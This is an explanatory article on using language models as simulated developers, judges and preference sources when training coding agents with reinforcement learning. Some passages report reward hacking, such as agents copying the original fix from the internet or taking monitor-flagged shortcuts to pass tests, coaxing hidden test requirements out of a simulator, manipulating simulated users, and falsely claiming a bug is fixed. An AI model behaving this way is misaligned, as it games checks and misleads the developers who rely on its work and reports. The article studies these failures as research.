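# Simulated human feedback in place of real reviewers when training coding agents

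## What is simulated human feedback, and where does it enter training?

Simulated human feedback is feedback that a language model produces in place of a person, so that another model can learn from it. Here the learner is a coding agent, a language model that reads a repository (a software project's files and their history), runs commands and edits code over many steps to carry out a request. Companies and researchers train such agents by reinforcement learning, which needs a score for how good each attempt was. For software that people will use, the score should reflect what those people think of the work. Asking them every time is slow and expensive, so researchers have language models reply, correct, rate or approve instead. The idea predates coding agents. AlpacaFarm, a 2023 framework, simulated human feedback for general instruction-following.

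In an ordinary session, a developer might tell the agent that a button in a web application does nothing and ask for a fix. The agent searches the repository, edits two files and reports that the button now works. The developer reloads the page, finds that the button still does nothing, and sends a screenshot. The agent looks again and edits a different file. The developer tries the button, is satisfied, and commits the change, saving it to the project's history. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 recorded sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, includes a real exchange in which the agent likewise announces a successful fix and the user answers with a screenshot of the feature still broken.

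A model could stand in for the developer at any of these points:

- **The request.** A model can write the opening message, often from a full task description that the agent never gets (a hidden specification).
- **Answers.** If the agent asks which button, a model can reply.
- **The objection.** A model can look at the edits and report what is wrong with them.
- **Permission.** Some agents ask before they run a command, and a model can allow or refuse it.
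- **The verdict.** A model can score the finished work, or pick the better of two versions.
- **The commit.** A model can predict whether the developer would keep the code.

"Simulated reviewer" is the general term for a model used in any of these places. A user simulator writes the developer's turns in the session, and a large language model (LLM) judge scores or compares finished work.

Researchers call this kind of objection pushback, but they define it differently. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded coding sessions, counts a message as pushback if the person corrects the agent, rejects its work, interrupts it, or changes course because of what it did. It also counts questions that doubt one of the agent's choices, but not messages that supply information the agent could not have had. Baumann and colleagues treat providing missing information as a correction, and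 they count interruptions separately. The pushback rates in the two works are therefore not directly comparable.

### Whose feedback?

"Reviewer" also covers people in different positions. One is the user in the session, who wants something and has to live with the result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the team that develops the Qwen language models, points out that people often cannot state their full expectations until a wrong result exposes an omission.

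Maintainers decide whether a proposed change may enter a shared project, and they may never have seen the conversation that led to it. They judge the finished change against the project's habits and plans. Many training tasks for coding agents come from proposed changes on the code-hosting site GitHub, and *The Verification Horizon* warns that the real intent behind these changes may lie in offline discussions, old conventions or maintainers' expectations that the written task leaves out.

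Paid annotators label or compare outputs under a written guide. They have no stake in the code and usually work from the record alone. They can judge some things from that record more reliably than others. In a paper by Baumann and colleagues, two of the authors, rather than hired annotators, sorted 90 user messages into pushback categories and agreed on 80. Their agreement was much weaker when they rated the success of 90 whole sessions from 0 to 100, with an intraclass correlation of 0.50, where 1 is perfect. Annotators can tell fairly easily from a transcript whether a user complained, but not whether the user got what they wanted. Reproducing annotators' labels therefore doesn't establish that a model can predict a user's reaction or a maintainer's decision to merge.

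### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$. It is a rule for choosing the next action, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The policy attempts a task, and the attempt receives a reward, which is a single number. For a coding agent, an attempt is an entire run of messages, commands and edits. An update then changes $\theta$ so that actions from well-rewarded attempts become more likely and actions from badly rewarded ones less likely. The updated policy makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

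"Well-rewarded" needs a standard of comparison. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and judges each attempt against that prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, dropped the second network and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of attempt $i$ is

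$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, as *COPO* (2025) explains. When the reward comes only at the end, every token (word fragment) in the attempt gets the same advantage, so the formula alone does not distinguish the edit that fixed the bug from edits that did nothing. The full objective also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model.

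$A_i$ does not change if the same amount is added to every reward in the group, or if every reward is multiplied by the same positive factor. A reviewer, human or simulated, who is equally generous to every attempt therefore does no damage, but one who favors longer or more confident answers does. If nearly all attempts in a group get the same score, they provide little training signal, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses that this holds no matter how many of those attempts were wrong. The model therefore learns nothing from a reviewer who approves every attempt.

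### Why use a substitute?

*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts at each math question and used a trained model to score them. If a developer gave the feedback in a similar loop for coding, they would have to go through 64 sessions about one bug, replying and giving a verdict in each, before the policy changed and the next round began. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training user simulators, describes conversations with real people as costly, difficult to reproduce and hard to scale. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that research on coding agents has neglected the people who use them, says the field faces a choice between expensive human studies and benchmarks with no human in them, and has mostly chosen the benchmarks.

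More money would help with cost and somewhat with speed, but it would not make old feedback fit a new policy. Feedback is most useful on the current policy's own attempts, and logs of past sessions record people's reactions to different attempts. If the new policy edits a different file, the developer's logged objection is about an edit that policy never made.

*DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a simple method that trains a model on its own correct answers. One version used answers generated by the model as it stood before training, and the other used answers from the current model. The two did about equally well early in training, but the second was clearly ahead later, when the current model had moved away from its starting point. The experiment used a small model on mathematics, so it supports the principle of training on fresh answers but doesn't provide an estimate of the gain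 for code.

A simulator can respond to the policy's latest behavior as often as training requires. Companies with many live users can instead get fresh reactions from those users. The developers of the code editor Cursor prefer this approach because the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

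### Replying and scoring are different jobs

A simulated reviewer can enter the training loop in two places. It can write the developer's turns, as part of the environment like the file system or the compiler, or it can score the result and so provide the reward.

Phan and colleagues express this division in symbols. Let $H_t$ be the conversation up to and including the user's latest message, and $c$ the task description. The agent draws its response $y_t$ from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H_t)$. The simulator $u$ then draws the next user message $x_{t+1}$ from $u(\cdot \mid c, H_t, y_t)$. The completed conversation is a trajectory $\tau$, to which a separate function assigns the reward $R(c, \tau)$. Training raises the expected value of $R$ over the trajectories that the agent and simulator produce together. The simulator therefore strongly influences which trajectories occur but does not change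 the reward function.

For code, it is easy to separate the feedback a model receives during an attempt from the reward. Lin and Tomlin (2025) observe in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* that the reward can be whether the final program is correct, regardless of who played the user. The separation also works without a simulated user, as in *RLEF* (2025), a method for training models on competitive programming problems. During an attempt, the model sees its failures on a small set of public tests and revises its program. A more complete set of private tests then determines the reward.

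One model can also both play the user and assess the assistant. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has its simulator write a private assessment of the assistant's output, including a rating and a reaction, before it writes the user's next message. Phan and colleagues keep the task reward separate but add a coach model that turns the simulated user's private thoughts and next message into notes on how the agent could have served the user better. Training uses those notes as word-by-word guidance, so the simulator influences both the conversation and what the agent learns from it.

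An error in the simulated replies doesn't change the scoring rule, but it means the agent earns its reward in unrealistic situations. Phan and colleagues measured this effect on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, by keeping one agent fixed and changing only who played the customer. The agent, built on GPT-5.5, succeeded in 63.6% of interactions with real users and in 82.4 to 84.4% with three leading commercial models as the user. Two smaller pretrained models made the task harder than real people did, lowering success by about 15 and 16 percentage points. The benchmark doesn't involve code, and the size of the gap may well differ for coding agents. But the mechanism should carry over, since a simulated developer who volunteers every requirement makes the agent's job easier than a terse real one would.

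With such an easy partner, training may not reward an agent for asking questions. Suppose half of the attempts in a group ask the simulated developer a sensible question and half go ahead without asking, but the developer supplies the missing detail to all of them. They all succeed and earn equal rewards, so every attempt has an advantage of zero and training does not favour asking. Lin and Tomlin give the example of a simulated student who understands any explanation at once, so a tutor model trained with that student isn't rewarded for finding better explanations. They also expect that, with enough training, a model will find any manipulative message that raises its reward by making the simulated user more cooperative, even though no human would respond that way.

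When the score is wrong, the agent learns the wrong lesson even from realistic situations. *The Verification Horizon* distinguishes false positives, where a wrong solution gets a good score and training reinforces it, from false negatives, where a correct solution gets a bad score and training discourages it. In reward hacking, the agent raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, for instance by finding the original fix on the internet and copying it.

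Faulty scores and faulty simulated replies therefore need different remedies. A careful, independent check of the finished code will tend to expose a faulty score. The same check can miss a fault in the replies, because the code may be entirely correct for a user who explained everything. That fault shows up when a real developer, who explains much less, works with the agent.

### The signals available for code

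With tests, the first row of the table below, a program computes the reward, and opinion is not involved at that stage. Researchers call this a verifiable reward.

| Signal | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Whether the code, when run, does what the tests check | Anything nobody wrote a test for, and how the agent got there |
| LLM judge | Readability, design and fit with the request, as far as the material shows them | Behaviour that appears only in use, unless the judge can run the program |
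| Simulated replies | How the agent asks, listens and recovers over a session | Wishes that are not in the simulator's instructions |
| Preference data (which of two outputs a person chose) | Relative quality, including matters of taste | The reason, and whether either output was good enough |
| Implicit feedback (keeping, reverting or rewriting the agent's code) | What developers did with the work | Why they did it |

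Tests have a strong claim to objectivity, but they can still check the wrong thing. For its training tasks, *The Verification Horizon* takes a change that a real project accepted, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and requires that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. This ensures that the check works, but not that it matches the task description. The faulty cases in the paper include tests of functionality that the description never mentions, and tests whose expected output includes a typo from the original code. Writing new tests doesn't easily solve this. Wang and colleagues note that developers rarely write tests before they prompt an agent, and that when the agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence.

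Simulated replies depend on what the simulator can inspect. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark built around a simulated developer, the simulator has a persona and the task instructions. It receives a snapshot of the agent's changes with each message and can search the agent's workspace with read-oriented commands such as git, grep and find. The user in the opening session objected because the button on the screen did not work. A simulator limited to read-oriented commands would have to infer that failure from the source code.

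Data on preferences and behaviour come from real people but don't include their reasons. Wang and colleagues cite Copilot Arena, which collects developers' choices between code suggestions during their daily work and ranks models quite differently from static benchmarks. Developers of agents commonly use such comparisons to train a reward model, which then acts as a simulated judge in place of the people who made the choices.

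Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into users' commits. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% survived. They don't take the higher rate as evidence of better code, since those users may have looked less closely. The dataset doesn't include sessions whose output the user abandoned altogether, so even 59.4% probably overstates how much agent code users keep.

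### Three tests of a reward signal

*The Verification Horizon* proposes three criteria for any signal of this sort. A signal is scalable if it can be produced cheaply in the amounts that training needs, faithful to the extent that it reflects the user's true intent, and robust if its judgements hold up across varied and hostile inputs, even as an increasingly strong policy optimises against them. The Qwen team judges that most existing signals meet two of the three. Unit tests are scalable and relatively robust but reflect little of the user's intent, LLM judges are scalable and faithful but can be exploited, and expert human review is faithful and robust but does not scale.

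The paper's data suggest that this scheme slightly overrates both automatic signals. On three benchmarks of repository repair, an agent trained against tests alone passed them without any suspicious behaviour in 40.2% of runs on average. In a further 28.6%, it passed after taking what a behaviour monitor flagged as a shortcut, such as looking up the original fix. Roughly two passes in five were therefore suspect. A flag doesn't prove cheating, but these results cast doubt on the description "relatively robust". Adding the monitor's penalties during training cut the suspect passes to 0.6% of runs and raised the clean ones to 60.5%, so the robustness came from the tests and the monitor together.

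It is equally uncertain how well LLM judges reflect human judgment. The Qwen team had two judge models use detailed checklists to score eight models' attempts at each of 671 web-development tasks. The judges ranked the eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34 to 41% of individual head-to-head comparisons. Ties may explain part of that low figure. Because GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, the head-to-head figure is more relevant to training than the agreement on overall rankings.

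The Qwen team regards users themselves as the most faithful verifiers, since the intent is theirs. A simulated user aims to provide that faithfulness for what a model judge costs. Whether it succeeds depends on whether the written specification matches what a person would have wanted, and whether the simulator reacts as that person would have. Like the judges, the simulator is a language model, and its robustness under optimisation can't be assumed without testing.

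## How is a simulated developer built?

To play a developer, a language model needs a description of what the developer wants and a way to decide when to mention it. Designers can take these from a written issue, invent them, reconstruct them from a recorded session, or train a model on real users' messages until it can supply them itself. The designs below are ordered roughly from least to most real human data. Researchers built nearly all the coding simulators to benchmark finished agents, but the same simulators could play the user during training.

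An invented session helps compare them. A developer asks an agent to repair the Save button in a web application. The agent edits a file and immediately commits the change, and the developer objects that they wanted to try it first. After trying it, they ask for the button to turn grey during a save. Later, a new agent gets the same opening request and makes the same edit, but it reports that the button works and leaves the change uncommitted. The recorded objection to the commit no longer applies, so the simulated developer has to write something else.

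### Role-playing from a hidden specification

The simplest design starts with a precise issue and a model told to act as the person who filed it. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues, so that agents had to ask the user for missing details. Agents that asked performed up to 74% better than agents that couldn't interact. Much of an agent's success therefore depends on what the simulator reveals.

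*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) reduces the agent's starting information further, to a single line of conversation. A model first sees only the issue's title and rephrases it as an opening question to a pair programmer, so it can't leak details from the body. In a second prompt, the model sees the full issue, corrects any misreading of what the user wants, and cuts every detail that can be removed without changing the user's broad aim. King and Flanigan then checked all the queries by hand and changed 13% of them, mostly because the queries asked an open-ended question instead of requesting a fix. They suggest that a pipeline for training tasks could skip the manual check.

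For the rest of the conversation, the simulator works from the full issue. Its prompt forbids volunteering information, inventing answers or offering to run code. If the agent asks for an error trace, the simulator must paste all of it, but the simulator may answer only some of the questions if the agent asks many at once. The same model then checks each draft reply for eleven kinds of violation, such as oversharing or claiming to have read code that it can't see, and rewrites the reply if it finds one.

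Human annotators judged 99.1% of replies faultless with this check and 84.1% without it. They assessed whether the simulator kept to the issue, its goal and the limits of its setting. High scores therefore mean that the simulator follows its instructions, but the person who filed the issue might have replied differently. The replies do help the agent. When King and Flanigan replaced them with a notice that the user was unavailable, the success rate of an agent built on GPT-5-mini fell from 68% to 40% on a sample of 50 tasks.

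The simulated developer in *SWE-INTERACT* takes more initiative than one that mostly answers the agent's questions. It has the complete task description but opens with a vague request and approves almost any reasonable plan. Once the agent has produced an implementation, the simulator raises one missing requirement per message until it has covered the description. This design is based on recorded sessions, in which developers often state or revise their requirements only when they review the agent's work.

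One study compared a simulator given a detailed prompt with a neutral one that had the same task and tools but only a generic instruction to introduce the requirements. In a task on a networking library, the neutral simulator put the whole specification in its opening message and approved the first implementation, while the one with the detailed prompt spread its requirements over six messages. Across the benchmark, the detailed prompt nearly doubled the number of exchanges for four of the five agents tested. It also lowered success for four of the five, but only by two to five tasks out of 75, so its effect on the number of exchanges is much clearer than its effect on success.

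Agents solve fewer tasks when the simulated user reveals requirements slowly. With the same final tests, the best agents solved about half of the tasks when they had the full description and about a quarter when they had to work through the simulated user. Some of that drop occurs because the simulator leaves out requirements. In an audit of failed runs, about 12% of the failure labels were for cases where the simulator never mentioned a requirement that the tests checked. In one case, the user asked for a function that takes a web address and a list of allowed hosts, but the tests also called it without the list. During training, an agent would receive a low reward there even though it did what the user asked.

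In the Save-button session, the hidden specification would probably describe a working button that turns grey during a save. It would likely omit the developer's wish to try a change before the agent commits it, because that wish concerns how the work proceeds rather than the finished software. King and Flanigan tell their simulator to acknowledge a correct progress report that contains no question, so it would reply with something like "Sounds good", and the grey button might never be mentioned. The *SWE-INTERACT* simulator reviews committed work, and its prompt tells it to ask for a commit or an exact list of changes if there is nothing to inspect. It might therefore ask the new agent to commit, which the recorded developer objected to.

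### Adding a persona

A persona is a description of the user that the simulator has to act out. King and Flanigan wrote five and assigned one, with a name, to each problem to make the conversations more varied. *SWE-INTERACT* has only one, based on thousands of real messages from SWE-chat. It combines that dataset's most common type of user, the "Expert Nitpicker", with the most common way of working, in which the agent writes more than 99% of the code. The Expert Nitpicker writes short, casual messages, cares about exact interface details and keeps adding requirements until satisfied. *SWE-Journey* (2026) covers a wider range of users, with four personas drawn from real interactions. An agent trained only with the most common type of user would get no practice with, say, a beginner who can't judge the code.

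Two models can also play the same persona very differently. With GPT-5.5 as the coding agent, a simulator built on Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 7 exchanges and 24 workspace inspections per task, while one built on GPT-5.5 averaged 13 and 120. *SWE-INTERACT* credits the more thorough GPT-5.5 simulator with better final results, but in its data, success with that simulator rose for two of the five coding agents, stayed the same for one and fell slightly for two.

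In these designs, the persona mainly affects how the simulator communicates. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also uses it to decide what the agent must do. A persona is written as $p = (s, R)$, where $s$ is the user's fixed profile and $R$ is a set of extra requirements that follow from it. For example, a first-time contributor to a project may need the agent to keep the fix separate from other changes in the workspace and explain what went wrong. The designers decide in advance when the user will mention each requirement and what evidence will show that the agent has met it.

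A separate program, the controller, then runs the session. It selects the next requirement, and the simulator puts it into the user's words. After the agent responds, an evaluator checks the result. If the agent has met the requirement, the controller moves on to the next one. Otherwise, the simulator gives feedback and the agent tries again. The simulator can't add conditions to the scoring or grant permissions that the controller hasn't authorised.

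The shared personas in *PersonaCodeBench* come from the researchers' own templates, so they are based less on real users than the single persona in *SWE-INTERACT*. The researchers also looked for tasks that a reference agent could solve in their original form but failed once they added the persona. The best agent satisfied both the original task and the persona's requirements in 48% of the 100 publicly released cases. Because of how the tasks were selected, this result doesn't measure how often real users' preferences would cause an agent to fail.

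### Replaying a recorded session

In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned 109 of 11,260 recorded coding sessions into tasks. Fixed rules first selected sessions with several real user messages, actual code edits and an established public repository. A language model then rejected sessions whose main result depended on something outside the repository, such as a deployment or private credentials. For each remaining candidate, an agent reconstructed the project at the right commit and wrote the tests and the simulator's prompt. This selection favours self-contained work with a clear result, and the authors acknowledge that it covers ambiguous, open-ended tasks poorly.

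The new agent receives the real user's first message. Because the later messages responded to what the original agent did, the simulator's prompt lists them with the conditions under which the user would send each one. After every agent turn, the simulator receives

- a fixed analysis of the original session, including what the user wanted and when they intervened;
- a summary of the new agent's latest turn, including its changes to the files;
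- a record of earlier turns and of its own decisions.

The simulated developer then chooses one of five actions: ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, ask the agent to check something external, or stay silent. When it stays silent, which is the default, the agent gets a neutral instruction to continue, and the original user's message remains available for later.

The simulator can therefore change the timing of the user's messages while keeping their content and order close to the original. Wu and colleagues matched the simulator's messages against the original requests to check whether the agents still received them. For each of the seven agents tested, the simulator conveyed a weighted share of between 0.71 and 0.74 of the requests. Some of the shortfall may be harmless, since a user has no reason to request something the agent has already done.

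In the Save-button session, the objection might have the condition "the agent has committed the change before the user tried it". The new agent hasn't done this, so the simulator withholds the objection. If the turn summary indicates that the button works, the simulator can move on to asking for a grey button.

The simulator's task is harder when the new agent asks a question the recorded developer was never asked, such as "Shall I commit this?", because the script contains no answer. *SWE-WhatIf* tested this simulator and found that it mostly became passive when no scripted message fit, either accepting the agent's work or telling the agent to continue. An agent that has just asked about committing could easily take "continue" as a yes.

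### From a script to an intent model

*SWE-WhatIf* also starts from recorded sessions, but tries to recover the reasons behind the user's messages. In its intent model, an intent is an outcome or piece of information that the user wanted. Each intent has criteria for satisfying it, and may have conditions that must be met before the user raises it or gives it up.

One model drafts the intent model from the recording, a second reviews the draft and a third corrects it. Several rules keep the intent model from being tied too closely to the old agent's solution. For instance, a criterion can require a particular function name only if the user specified it or the project already contained it, and a particular approach only if the user explicitly requested or accepted it.

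During a replay, each intent has a state. It is blocked while its conditions are unmet, open when the user could bring it up, and raised once the user has done so. It becomes dropped if it no longer applies, or abandoned if the agent has stopped making progress on it. After each agent turn, the simulator goes through a cycle:

1. Assess. A language model reads the agent's message, its tool calls and their results, and judges which criteria and conditions they meet.
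2. Update. Ordinary code uses those judgements to change the intents' states. If later work undoes something the agent had got right, the criterion becomes unmet again.
3. Respond. A language model picks from the open intents and the raised ones that still have unmet criteria, and writes the next message. It follows a profile of the recorded user's style, including typical message length, punctuation and how often they wrote "please".

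One recorded user asked for a small change to a command's help text, then asked for a hint for users after a code review suggested adding one. The intent model made the second request conditional on a review suggesting the hint. In one replay, the new agent's review did not suggest it, and the simulator never mentioned it. In another replay with the same agent, the review did suggest the hint, and the simulator asked for it in its next message.

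Most conditions are simpler than this. Across 89 sessions, 137 of the 230 conditions required only that the agent satisfy another intent first. Only 6 of the 491 intents had a condition under which the user would drop them, so the models contain few cases where users change their minds because of something they learned.

For the Save button, the model could turn the objection into a criterion that the agent must not commit before the developer has tried the change. The new agent meets this criterion, so the simulator has nothing to object to. If the simulator judges that the button works, it can ask for the grey state in the developer's usual style. If the agent later commits an edit too early, it fails the criterion and the simulator can object. A script that keeps the original order of messages may already be past the objection by then. The paper's tests suggest that this flexibility matters,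 since only replays with the intent model reliably favoured agents that avoided the behaviour users had complained about.

The simulator can still raise only objections that the recording supports. If a new agent fills the code with unnecessary comments and the recorded user had no reason to mention comments, the simulator ignores them. It also assumes that the user accepted anything they didn't object to. An agent trained with it could develop habits that real developers dislike without receiving a complaint.

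### Training a simulator on people's messages

Researchers can also train the simulator itself. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the messages that real users wrote. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, cite UserLLM as an example trained on human conversations. In the notation introduced earlier, the usual training loss is

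$$\mathcal{L}(u) = -\sum_t \log u(x_{t+1} \mid c, H_t, y_t)$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is now the real user's next message. The loss falls as the simulator $u$ gives that message a higher probability, given the task $c$, the conversation $H_t$ and the agent's response $y_t$. If no task description exists, $c$ drops out.

This loss treats the recorded message as the only correct answer, although a developer with a broken button could have written "still dead" or "nothing happens when I click". *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains for plausibility instead. In its method, Turing-RL, the simulator writes a response, and an LLM judge who is given the user's history scores how hard the response is to tell from the real user's. The simulator is then trained with reinforcement learning to raise that score. Turing-RL beat the alternatives in automatic and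 human evaluations on chat conversations and Reddit discussions.

Those results don't include coding sessions, where a simulator has to do more than sound like the user. It could match a developer's style perfectly and still report a problem in code that works. In the Save-button session, a simulator trained this way could reflect the developer's dislike of early commits only if their earlier messages showed it.

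A single score also tells the simulator little about what was wrong with its response. The method of Sun and colleagues, called DITTO, adds written criticism. The simulator is now the policy $\pi_\theta$, and training on a prompt $x$ goes as follows:

1. The simulator writes a draft, $y_0 \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$.
2. An LLM judge gives it a reward $r_0$ and written feedback $h$, such as a comment that the simulated person was too polite.
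3. The simulator writes a refined version using that feedback, $y_1 \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, h)$, which receives its own reward $r_1$.
4. Training repeats this for $G$ drafts and applies GRPO to all $2G$ attempts together.

The update calculates the probability of the refined versions from $x$ alone, as if the simulator had written them without seeing the feedback, so the model learns to produce the better response unaided. A second update on the refined versions trains it to use feedback better.

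Sun and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on ten tasks, including social interaction, role-play and user simulation. Its average score rose from 0.533 to 0.678 with ordinary GRPO and to 0.726 with DITTO, so most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and the rest from the written feedback. On one of the two user-simulation tasks, ordinary GRPO raised the score from 0.469 to 0.863, and DITTO reached 0.930. None of the ten tasks involves a developer working with a coding agent. An LLM judge also provides the training signal, so the simulator may learn whatever behaviour that judge rates as human.

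### What should the simulator be able to see?

| Simulator | What it has about the task | What it sees of the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| King and Flanigan | The full issue | The agent's messages |
| *SWE-INTERACT* | The full task description, including exact interfaces | Messages, a snapshot of the changes, and files it can search |
| Wu and colleagues | An analysis of the recorded session | A summary of each turn, including file changes |
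| *SWE-WhatIf* | The intent model | Messages, tool calls and their results |

A simulator that sees only the agent's messages can't check what the agent did, so it may approve the work of an agent that wrongly claims to have fixed a broken Save button. Giving the simulator more access helps, but it can also make the simulator more attentive than a typical developer. *SWE-WhatIf*'s simulated user reads every tool call and result, and the paper acknowledges that a real developer may only skim them.

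Hidden tests and reference solutions are riskier to share with the simulator. King and Flanigan withhold both, along with comments on the original issue, because these could contain the solution. *SWE-INTERACT* also withholds its final tests.

Suppose a hidden test checks that a second click on the Save button does nothing while the first save is in progress. If the simulator has seen the test, it can reveal this requirement when the agent asks whether anything is missing. Even if the simulator is forbidden to mention the test, the agent can still learn from each refusal by submitting version after version if the simulator approves only code that would pass. Under GRPO, attempts that extract the requirement from the simulator could earn higher rewards than attempts that look for the problem in the code. Training would then favour a strategy that fails with real developers, who have no such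 test to consult.

A full specification can cause a milder form of the same leak. *SWE-INTERACT* takes its final tests from existing benchmarks, and those tests expect particular interfaces. Its simulated user is supposed to act like a busy person who doesn't look closely at details, but in the networking task it gives the exact names of six counters. Without them, an otherwise correct solution could fail because of a name. *SWE-WhatIf* can leave such names open because an LLM judge scores the result against general goals. This gives the agent more freedom but makes the reward depend on the judge's accuracy.

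Designers can limit leaks by instructing the simulator not to overshare or by checking its replies, as King and Flanigan do. *PersonaCodeBench* goes further by using a controller to decide what the user may reveal and check each proposed message, so disclosure depends less on the role-playing model to withhold information.

Legitimate simulated feedback can still be more precise than a real developer's. *SWE-WhatIf* passes the judge's reasoning about each unmet criterion to the model that writes the simulated user's replies, so a reply can point out, for example, that the agent built a program but never ran it. A real developer who sees only that the Save button does nothing would leave the agent to work out why.

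## What does feedback from real developers contain, and what does training on it achieve?

Several of the simulators described above take their personas or tasks from SWE-chat, a set of coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. These sessions also show how real developers react without being prompted to behave a certain way, so simulated developers can be checked against them. Some companies have trained agents directly on such reactions.

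### What developers do in recorded sessions

The sessions come from developers who installed Entire, an open-source tool that logs their work with a coding agent and links each log to the resulting commits. Baumann and colleagues search GitHub for public repositories with such logs and download them. Their September 2026 snapshot covers 707 repositories, and the SWE-chat figures below come from it unless marked as April figures.

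The SWE-chat website, *Coding Agent Interactions From Real Users in the Wild* (2026), gives figures for Claude Code, the Anthropic agent used in about 69% of the sessions. Users pushed back in 45.7% of the turns analysed and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The agent asked for clarification in 3.4% of turns, less than a tenth as often as users pushed back. The paper puts that rate at 3.0 to 3.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote.

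These rates are less precise than their decimals suggest. A small language model labelled the messages, and on 100 messages that people had also labelled, it distinguished pushback from other messages correctly 79% of the time. It was also instructed to count a change of mind, such as "actually, let's do X instead", as a correction, even if the agent did nothing wrong. Pushback rarely means that a session failed. Another model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored at least 50. A simulated developer who never objects is unrealistic, but a reward that treats every objection as a failure would penalize a lot of successful work.

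Objections also cluster around certain tasks and moments. Users pushed back on 74% of prompts about an application's visible interface, such as where to put the Save button. They also tended to interrupt just as the agent finished a plan and was about to carry it out. The command that ends Claude Code's planning mode makes up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. The simulators in the previous section give feedback only after the agent has finished its turn, so an agent trained with them is never interrupted partway through a turn during that training.

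Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit in order and tagged each line with its author to find out what happened to the agent's code. The 59.4% survival figure is the share of all lines the agent wrote that reached a commit. The share is 65.4% if we exclude lines that the agent itself later replaced. People deleted 29.8% of the agent's output, which accounts for most of the loss. These deletions seem to be real rejections, since 92 of the 100 checked by hand did not reappear in the commit in any form.

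Survival was 44.3% in the April 2026 release. Agents may have improved greatly over the summer, but the sample also changed. The number of sessions more than tripled, the number of repositories rose from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

A bigger problem is that the data omits sessions whose output the user abandoned. Baumann and colleagues estimate that the average success rating, 73.2, would fall to 65.9 if abandoned sessions made up 10% of the total and each scored zero, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%. Nobody knows the true share. The developers are also early adopters working in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. Developers working on a company's private code may behave differently.

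### Choosing between two outputs

Recorded sessions show how people react to a single agent. Preference data show what they choose when they have an alternative.

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects developers' votes inside the code editor. Its extension to Visual Studio Code shows two completions from different models, one above the other, where the developer is typing. The developer votes by inserting one of them with a keyboard shortcut, or can ignore both and keep typing. The extension randomises the order and waits until both completions are ready, so that a faster model doesn't win just by appearing first. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

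A Bradley–Terry model turns such votes into a ranking. It gives each model $a$ a strength $\beta_a$ and sets the probability that $a$ beats $b$ to

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{\beta_a}}{e^{\beta_a}+e^{\beta_b}}$$

Fitting the strengths to the votes takes account of which opponents each model happened to face.

The resulting ranking barely correlated with those from three static coding benchmarks (rank correlations between -0.15 and 0.10). It agreed better with the coding votes in Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers in a chat window (0.62). Each comparison involves ten models at most, so these correlations are rough. Chi and colleagues attribute the low correlations with the benchmarks to a difference in tasks, since developers in an editor mostly want a missing piece of existing code filled in, while the benchmarks tend to set self-contained problems. Developers' preferences were fairly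 stable across programming languages but varied a lot between kinds of task, such as web development and algorithm design. A simulated judge that agrees with developers on one kind of task may therefore disagree with them on another.

Benchmarks sometimes agree with people more closely than this. In *RSI Arena* (2026), where people rated chat answers from ten models, human ratings and benchmark results correlated at 0.73. The benchmarks closest to the task agreed best with the human ratings. Two in which a language model judges chat answers correlated at 0.95 and 0.85, while two sets of competition mathematics correlated at 0.10 and -0.30. People also preferred longer answers, which won 72% of the 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. Adjusting for style cut the spread between the best and worst models from 365 rating points to 208. The longer answers may have been more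 complete, which is a good reason to prefer them, but a reward model trained on such votes could learn to reward length alone. These votes concern chat, and developers may well like long code less.

A developer can judge a completion by reading its few lines, and the median vote in Copilot Arena came seven seconds after the completions appeared. An agent's work takes longer to assess, and often the only way is to run it. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) has participants play two browser games, built for the same task by different agent configurations, and vote without knowing which configuration built which. Playing the game would expose a dead button that reading the code might miss. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also uses execution to get more reliable preferences about generated code.

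*3D GameDev Arena* lets participants answer that both games are bad, but its scoring discards this information by counting the answer as half a win for each side, the same as a tie between two good games. The ranking therefore can't show whether the agents are all excellent or all poor. A developer deciding whether to commit a change needs to know if it is good enough, and a comparison with another agent's work isn't enough to determine that.

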